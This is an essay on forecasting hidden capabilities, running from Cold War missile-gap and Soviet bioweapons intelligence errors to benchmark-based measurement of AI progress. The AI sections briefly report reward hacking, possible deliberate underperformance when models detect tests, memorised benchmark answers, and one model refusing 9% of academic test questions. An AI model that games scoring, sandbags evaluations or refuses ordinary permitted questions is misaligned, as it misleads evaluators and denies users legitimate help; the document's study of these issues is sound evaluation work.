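In a footnote to the August 1958 estimate, the agencies explained that they had picked the early estimates' figures of 100 and 500 missiles arbitrarily. The figures were meant as some measure of how fast the Soviet Union could produce and deploy ICBMs, not as a forecast. The CIA repeated the warning that November.

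Estimates of what the Soviet Union could build were easily mistaken for predictions of what it would build. In 1959 Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, testified that the Soviet Union "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future". The following January his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the agencies now looked at what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. Senators demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. Historians have also confused the two. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the agencies' first estimate put 100 missiles in the field by the middle of 1959 and as many as 500 two years later, but those figures described the fastest schedule the agencies thought possible.

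The later estimates were supposed to be about Soviet intentions, but they still drew on production capacity. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the February 1960 range matched the output of one factory and the high end that of two. The agencies also considered what the Soviet Union might want. They calculated that 400–500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 could severely damage American bomber bases, but they saw no sign of the crash programme they judged such a force would require, so they settled on a smaller number. The Air Force thought that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority and would therefore build more. Neither side had found a launch site outside the test range.

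Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile. Their first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, flew well but was a poor weapon because it was huge, needed enormous support facilities, and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. They deployed four and worked on a smaller successor, the SS-7. The analysts saw that SS-6 tests were continuing and concluded that a large deployment would follow. Parkinson and Potter call the tests the strongest evidence available, but they were weaker evidence than they seemed because the SS-6 was also the main rocket of the Soviet space programme. Some flights would have continued even without plans to deploy it as a weapon.

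The number of tests was more informative. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 by the summer of 1959, and there had been only 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme, and the other agencies agreed. But they still expected hundreds of missiles, just a little later.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that mass production of ICBMs had begun, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper of June 1959. Khrushchev gained from the boast whether or not it was true, so the CIA should have given it very little weight.

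The agencies' own interests probably mattered too. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from a larger threat. But that can't explain why the CIA's and the State Department's estimates were also far too high. Garthoff puts more weight on the habit of assuming the worst when information was scarce. Analysts thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more defence than the country needed. They rarely considered that the Soviet Union might build more missiles in response to an American buildup. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, were more accurate on ICBMs and less accurate on shorter-range missiles.

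#### What the satellite photographs changed

By April 1960 an American working group had examined about 95 suspected Soviet missile launch sites. It could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam, and rated none of the others even "probable". The Air Force replied that U-2 spy planes had not covered enough of the Soviet Union. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates.

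A rough calculation supports the Army. The September 1961 estimate assumed eight launchers to a complex, so 150 launchers would need about 19 complexes. If the U-2s had photographed only 10% of the likely territory (an invented figure) and the complexes were scattered independently, the chance of missing all 19 would be 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, while the chance of missing a single complex would be 90%. Finding nothing would therefore be between six and seven times as likely with one complex as with 19. The real evidence was weaker, because analysts could also fail to recognise a launch site in a photograph.

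The first successful photographic satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, and thought only one, at Plesetsk, might be operational. If there had been 19 operational complexes and half the territory had been covered, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 1 in 26,000. The analysts also knew better what to look for, because the sites in the field closely resembled installations at the test range.

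In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the West, told the CIA that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. In June, US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50–100 launchers. They cut the estimate to 10–25 only when photographs supported his claim.

The analysts made a good forecast for 1963 from the same photographs. For the low estimate, they assumed 10 working launchers, six complexes under construction and two more started by the end of the year. At eight launchers per complex, that made 74. For the high estimate, they assumed 25 working launchers, eight complexes under construction and four more to come, which made 121. They rounded the range to 75–125, and the actual number was later found to be 91. They based this forecast on building sites and the time it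 took to finish them, rather than on factories and motives as they had before.

The new photographs lowered some estimates but did not change the agencies' June estimate of 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which threatened mainly Europe.

### A weapons programme inside civilian biology

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or producing biological weapons. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists, 2012) describes how the Soviet Union was then starting a massive expansion of its own programme, which became by far the largest any country has undertaken.

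The new part of the programme was Biopreparat. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) describes it as a network of secret laboratories disguised as a commercial organisation. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces it to a top-secret 1971 decree that gave priority to the military use of modern biotechnology. A second decree, in 1974, promoted the same science in medicine, farming and industry, so Soviet biologists could work on genetic engineering for either military or civilian purposes with similar training and equipment.

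Biopreparat could disguise weapons work as civilian work because both needed much of the same equipment. To make an anthrax vaccine for animals, for example, a factory grows a harmless strain of the anthrax bacterium in bulk. Soviet vets vaccinated 38.4 million animals against anthrax in 1947 and 140 million in 1960, according to Zilinskas. Knowing that a plant grew anthrax bacteria would therefore have told a foreign analyst little about whether it made weapons, since the country needed such plants for vaccines. The convention also allows defensive research, and Soviet institutes often did offensive and defensive work side by side.

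Few insiders knew the whole Soviet biological weapons programme. It was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because it was illegal, and even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how the top decisions were made. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners and analysts about military strategy. Zilinskas found that neither "biology" nor "biological" appears in the two volumes of results. Anyone who took the interviews as a complete account would have concluded that the programme did not exist.

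#### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The wind carried them over part of the city and on to six villages. Soviet officials blamed the deaths that followed on contaminated meat.

That explanation was plausible, since anthrax occurs naturally and killed 3,500 domestic animals in the Soviet Union in 1960 even after mass vaccination. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would have to find out whether the victims had breathed in the spores or eaten them, and whether they had all been downwind of the plant or had bought meat from the same place. Foreign scientists could not investigate this on site until the 1990s.

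An analyst who correctly suspected the plant would still have learned about only one site and one disease. The plant belonged to the Ministry of Defence, so the accident gave no indication of the size of Biopreparat, the civilian network, or of its work on genetic engineering. Production soon moved to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, after which monitoring the exposed site would not have tracked it.

#### What the defectors added

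Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, according to the University of Maryland (2013). He revealed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he claims to have given American officials their first comprehensive picture of the organisation. He had an interest in saying so, but a deputy director would have known about more of the institutes than the head of one.

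The programme's size is hard to state in a single number. Wright puts Biopreparat's staff at several thousand scientists and technicians. The Federation of American Scientists counts 1,000 to 2,000 of the scientists as experts on deadly pathogens. Neither figure includes the military institutes, and some of those counted must have worked part of the time on ordinary medicine.

The tenfold error about biological weapons was proportionally smaller than the CIA's error about missiles, but it lasted much longer. The Americans corrected the missile estimates within four years of the first ICBM test, while about 18 years passed between the decree that created Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection.

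The Soviet Union made the opposite mistake about the United States. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 Soviet officials visited former weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research. They complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued. In one version of the story, it had moved to universities and private companies, so touring the old laboratories could not disprove it. When research is easy to hide, outsiders can miss a real programme or keep believing in an imaginary one.

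### How far the comparison with AI holds

Data centres are the part of AI development that most resembles a missile force. They are large, stay in one place and take a long time to build, so outsiders can count those under construction and forecast computing capacity much as the analysts of September 1961 forecast launchers.

They can also repeat the mistake of 1957. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could train a very large model in three months using all its chips. If it needs 60% of them to serve customers and 25% for experiments, the same training run would take 20 months on the remaining 15%. An outsider who knows only the number of chips should report three months as the fastest possible schedule, and separately estimate what the developer is likely to do.

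Algorithms, research results and model weights (the numbers that training produces) are more like Biopreparat's research. They take up almost no space, and a building used to test a much better training method looks the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, which shows that these hidden factors can matter a great deal.

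AI developers sell their models, so outsiders can test them and establish a minimum for what the developer can do. Nobody could buy a sample of Biopreparat's work. The closest equivalent for missiles was test flights, which the Americans could track. Analysts used them to estimate, correctly, that the SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds and could carry a 6,000-pound warhead. They judged the missile's quality fairly well but were very wrong about how many there were. With AI, quantity is easier to estimate, because a developer can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has available. It is harder to judge the quality of models that the developer has not released.

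Secrecy is also weaker in AI companies than it was in the Soviet Union. Researchers can leave for a competitor, and companies have to tell investors something about their progress. A company would find it very hard to hide thousands of people's work for 18 years. But a better training method known to a few dozen employees might stay secret for six months, which can be longer than the gap between the leading AI company and its closest followers.

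## Measuring the public frontier from test scores and results

Outsiders can measure the public frontier directly instead of inferring it from chips or hiring. An analyst chooses tests and a fixed procedure for running every model on them, then puts the scores on a common scale and fits a trend to the highest scores. Finally, the analyst checks the trend against what models achieve outside the tests.

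### Choosing tests and running them

A test separates models best when they pass some of its tasks and fail others. It should also contain tasks well beyond current models, so that it still works for the next few. Private questions are safer than public ones because developers train their models on text from the web. A test also has to measure something definite. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of benchmarks for language models, found that roughly half test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" without a clear, uncontested definition, and that 38% reuse existing benchmarks or exams, whose questions the models may have memorised.

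Every model should take the test under the same conditions. Even on written questions, scores depend on the wording of the prompt and on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on tests in which the same model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration.

Tests of AI agents need additional rules. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model has to find and fix each bug, and software tests grade the fix. In Epoch AI's version of the test, described in its *SWE-bench Verified*, each model gets a standard set of tools and can process up to 2 million *tokens* (fragments of words) of new text per task. The model has no network access, and Epoch deletes the later history of each project so that the model can't look up the human fix.

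In February 2026 Epoch overhauled these tools, environments and limits, and scores rose significantly even though the models were the same. Epoch re-ran the key models and now shows only the new results by default. An analyst who combined the old and new scores on one chart would have seen a jump in February 2026 caused by the overhaul.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model to a benchmark:

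expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Two real benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6. On WeirdML the exponent is −0.08 × 4.6 = −0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI it is −0.21 × 4.6 = −0.97, which gives 72%. A model with an ECI of 140 would score about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates these two models much better, but is useful over a narrower range of ECI values.

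In practice only the scores are known, so Epoch has to infer the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 50% on an old test and 10% on a new one, and that both tests have a slope of 0.1. If the old test has a difficulty of 130, A's capability is also 130. A's score of 10% on the new test puts its capability about 22 points below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is about 152. Model B scores 50% on the new test, so its capability is also about 152. A and B can now be compared even though B never took the old test.

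Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, as ranges of values that could plausibly have produced all the scores. For each model, it reports the average of the plausible capability values with a 90% interval. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no intervals, and the other models' intervals describe their positions relative to these two. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0 or 100% reveal little about its capability.

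Epoch AI has published scores for models released up to early August 2026. These are the four highest:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

The data show that all four are well ahead of GPT-5, the leader in August 2025, but not which of the four is best, because their intervals overlap almost completely.

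A single scale also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. The index also has a possible conflict of interest, because it ranks Google DeepMind's models and Google DeepMind paid for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method. Some Google DeepMind staff also worked on the paper. Epoch owns the index and publishes the code, so others can check the ranking.

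### How METR calculates a time horizon

A task length of 12 hours is easier to understand than an ECI of 162, which means nothing to someone who doesn't know the scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR gets a figure in hours. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. The model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

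METR fits an S-shaped curve to the passes and failures. METR (2026) gives its equation, which can be written as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length for a human and β sets the steepness. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With h = 12 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6, the model would pass about 82% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours, so a "12-hour" model may be reliable only on tasks that take a person little more than an hour.

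The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. METR compares the model with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so an employee who knows the code might need far less than 12 hours for the same task.

METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and METR (2026) gives revised estimates for older models. The Opus 4.6 interval below comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last column is the top of each interval divided by the bottom.

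| Model | Estimated | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | January 2026 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 6.5 |

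#### Why the intervals widen near the ceiling

METR needs many tasks above and below the 50% point to locate it, but its longest tasks take about 30 hours. With β at 0.6, a model with a 5-hour horizon would pass about 25% of 30-hour tasks, and a model with a 66-hour horizon would pass about 62%. The 13-fold range for Opus 4.6 therefore depends on a modest difference in success on the longest tasks, and METR has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

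METR calculates the interval by drawing random samples from its own tasks and refitting the curve each time. If a sample leaves out most of the hard tasks that the model failed, the estimated horizon becomes much longer. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The interval for Mythos is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but its upper end is still well beyond the length of the longest task.

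The shape of the fitted curve can also distort a model's estimated time horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, which made its curve shallower and stretched it to the right. METR found that if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance would have been strictly better.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming someone with the right skills would agree to do it. METR had human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

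Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task, so they should always be quoted with the test they came from. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to WeirdML and puts Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

### Fitting a trend and looking for acceleration

Analysts usually fit trends to the models that set a record when they came out. Epoch finds that the ECI frontier has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The frontier for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year.

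Choosing particular dates can easily produce a faster rate. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 about five months later, a pace of 20 points a year. But both scores are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the rise could have been from 5 to 12 points, or 12 to 28 points a year, which includes the usual rate of 14. Over the next three months, the record rose by less than a point.

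Changing the tasks can also change the trend. For much the same models, time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on METR's old task set, but every 131 days on the new one. These rates are equivalent to 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth a year. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. One was a pair of lines, one for models with reasoning and one for models without.

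Release dates needed special care. If a company starts putting out three small upgrades in the time it used to take over one large one, the chart fills with recent points and progress can seem to have sped up. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways:

- every model that set a record on release
- only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best available score on each day, held level until the next record
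- daily scores along a straight line between one record and the next

A more flexible curve will almost always fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors on later models, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process. It mainly compared the curves by their average error over the six months after each cutoff date. Epoch also dropped single observations, or blocks of them, to see whether a different curve would have predicted best.

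Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, however Epoch prepared the data. The pair of lines did best on these three, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and progress roughly two to three times as fast afterwards. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate can't be determined from the data. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. That may be because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

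The three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on such tasks directly. Progress may not have sped up as much in other work. Because the result concerns a change in 2024, it can't confirm or refute the acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic in 2026. The public ECI trend was still straight in August, so it does not show that acceleration.

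### How scores mislead, and how to tell

#### Saturation

A saturated test is easy to recognise because the best models' scores bunch together below a ceiling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, according to Lee. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%.

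Near the top of a benchmark's range, small differences in score also produce large differences in estimated ability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 50% to 51% raises the estimate by 0.2 ECI points. Going from 98% to 99% raises it by 3.3 points, which is nearly three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, and a single mislabelled question could cause that change.

#### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

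SWE-bench Verified had both problems. OpenAI published the test in August 2024 after engineers screened its questions, and most developers adopted it. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated the remaining failures.

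OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some of the automatic tests accepted only one way of writing the fix and rejected others that worked just as well. One required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention or imply.

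About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the practical limit. Epoch had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%, and it now labels the test "Flawed".

A higher score might then only mean that a model had seen the answers. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only" that the bug report didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced the option. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and each could reproduce the human fix or exact wording for some of them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other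 developers to do the same.

An outsider can look for wrong answer keys without reading every question. One warning sign is that weak models get a question "right" more often than strong ones. The Stanford AI Lab used unusual patterns like this to pick questions for expert review, and up to 84% of those it ranked most suspicious were flawed.

Answer keys can also accept work that experts would reject. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, covering three projects in SWE-bench Verified, whether they would accept AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests. They would have turned down about half, according to METR's *Notes*, a list of its short research updates. The sample is small, but reading an 80% score as "fixes 80% of bugs" is probably a large overestimate.

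#### Weak prompting and tools

A model may fail because the tester gave it poor tools or too little compute. A jump in the score after the tester improves the set-up is a sign of this, and Epoch saw such a jump in February 2026. Before its main runs, METR tries each new model with different tools on a small, separate set of tasks, and afterwards it checks whether the model ran out of tokens.

Safety filters can have a similar effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when some testers let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, but significantly lower when testers counted refusals as failures. Anyone comparing it with other models has to decide whether to measure what customers can get from the product or what the underlying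 model can do.

#### Tuning to the test

A developer can also train a model on tasks very similar to those in a test without using the test questions themselves. The model will then do much better on that test than on other tests of the same skill. METR checked for a related gap by recalculating time horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

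Almost all of the difference came from a few public tasks in AI research. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR noted that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at optimisation problems elsewhere, so it suspects that a handful of tasks happened to suit the model. A gap like this is a reason to run more tests of the same skill before accusing a developer of training on the public tasks.

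#### Deliberate underperformance

A model that can tell when someone is testing it could do worse on purpose, for instance to seem less dangerous. In November 2026 METR examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. It found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because a scenario looks fake. A model would need this ability to underperform selectively, but the finding doesn't show that any model has done so. An analyst could look for a model that fails easy tasks while passing harder ones of the same kind, or whose score rises sharply after a little extra training.

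A developer can also deliberately limit a model's abilities. Anthropic's test report for Fable 5 describes measures that make the model less effective when a user asks for help with frontier AI development, such as building systems for pretraining. At first, users got no notice when this happened. Public tests of Fable 5's ability to do AI research may therefore underestimate what Anthropic's own staff can get from it.

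### Results outside the tests

#### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is a test that uses real commissions. It contains 240 projects worth a combined $144,000 from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with the work of the professional who was paid to do it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good.

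The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In the ECI's formula, the logarithm of the odds of success rises steadily with capability. It rose by 2.0 as scores went from 2.5% to 15.8%, and by 1.3 as they went from 15.8% to 41.3%. The second rise took only four or five months, so its monthly pace was slightly faster. It was much larger in percentage points, at 25 against 13, because scores on an S-shaped curve climb fastest in the middle. Some of the earlier gain also came from the Center for AI Safety's upgrades to the tools around the models.

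These scores are low for models that do very well on many coding tests, so success on well-defined, automatically graded problems overstated how much ordinary work AI could do. But the gap is closing quickly, and the 2.5% figure was badly out of date a year later.

#### The cost of an improvement

METR (2026) proposes comparing AI agents and people by what they achieve for the same money. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which both would improve something by the same amount. The agent would achieve more with a smaller budget, and the person would achieve more with a larger one.

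METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Two leading contributors said in interviews that speeding up training by 1% took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then gave agents a version that trained in about 86 seconds, so a 1% gain saved less than a second. An agent whose best gain was 1% would have an expenditure horizon of about $2,500, provided it had spent less than that.

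The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300, according to The Decoder. Even the highest is small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human work in the contest. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR re-ran their final versions, the gains turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

METR tested agents working alone, and a researcher using an agent might do much better than either would alone. METR also doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on the contest, which would make the agents look better than they are on new problems. The results are from July 2026 and leave out Fable 5, Opus 5 and all later models. If agents come to outperform researchers at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and the measure will stop working.

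#### Discoveries

If AI is making research faster, the number of discoveries should eventually rise. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records from three fields and looked for a change of slope around January 2026.

The change was sharpest in security. The table shows how many flaws each project or company disclosed, with 2026 counted up to the date given. The last column scales the 2026 count up to a full year and divides it by the 2025 count.

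| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl (file transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI is confirmed to have found 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws, but is mentioned in only 1.3% of Microsoft's. Counts like these also rise simply because people search harder, and companies have been spending heavily on searching. Many of the new finds are minor. Of the 15 curl flaws marked as found by AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating. Across all software, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number recorded rose by 45%, though attacks often come months after disclosure.

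In mathematics, new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. The number of papers is a poor measure of their value, so Cunningham and Rush also counted how many problems on well-known lists of open problems had been solved. AI had helped solve three in 2026 by August, which they called weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence has since become much stronger. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. In November AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The October results came from an unreleased model, so they are evidence about OpenAI's internal frontier.

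The pace of improvement in algorithms did not clearly change. Cunningham and Rush followed seven records, including the NanoGPT contest, data compression and the chess program Stockfish, which has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. AI had contributed to two of the seven, but none had sped up as security had. This puzzled them because researchers had reported that even a simple AI system could beat the best known solutions to several such problems.

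AI may be worse at this kind of work, or people may have spent less on it. Developers may also be keeping better training methods secret. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. If the company had not announced this, none of the seven public records would have shown it.

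## Measuring how far one developer or country trails another

When two developers' models have scores on the same test, an analyst can express the gap between them as time. The analyst finds the date when the leader first reached the follower's score and subtracts that date from the follower's release date. Most published estimates of this lag compare China with the United States, and people cite them in arguments about export controls and about slowing AI development.

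### A worked example

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, released its Kimi K2.6 model on 20 April 2026. In the data that Epoch AI published the following month, K2.6 had an ECI of 151.6. The table shows some of the American models that set records around that time. Epoch has since revised some of the scores slightly.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
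| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

The first American model to score at least 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released 153 days before K2.6. K2.6 was therefore about five months behind. But other reasonable choices give a lag of anywhere from under two and a half months to over six and a half.

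The measured lag depends partly on what counts as catching up. K2.6's 90% interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it may have been as good as several models that scored higher. Epoch allows for this by drawing random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculating the index each time. It counts the follower as level with an earlier leader if the follower comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If this rule puts K2.6 level with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, its lag would be measured from GPT-5.3 Codex and would be 74 days. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models is four months under the 5% rule and six months when the follower must score strictly higher.

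An analyst can also divide the gap in points by the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. On 20 April, K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, or 5.3 months at that pace. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap widened to 7.8 points, or 6.6 months. The lag counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release grew by only those three days. Dividing by the usual pace responds faster to a jump by the leader, but it assumes steady progress.

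Using a different test can also change the estimated gap. The online post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Moonshot's K2.6 scored 54, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 74 days earlier, scored 53. By this index, K2.6 was less than 74 days behind Anthropic's released models. The post adds that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Allowing for this raises the post's estimate to about six months.

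### Why points and per cent are not months

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, publishes the gap between Chinese and American models as a percentage. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that this gap averaged 10–15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3% by October, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model. These percentages don't show whether China's lag in time shrank in the same proportion.

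The 3% probably comes from LiveBench, a public set of tests. Inc. Russia reports that V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 there and Anthropic's best model 83.4, a difference of 2.8%. Measured by points missed, the gap is larger, because V4.1 Flash missed 14% more than Anthropic's model (18.9 against 16.6). How much time the 2.3-point gap represents depends on how steeply scores rise with capability. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, it would equal about 0.75 ECI points, or three weeks at the frontier's usual pace. With WeirdML's slope, it would be about two ECI points, or seven weeks.

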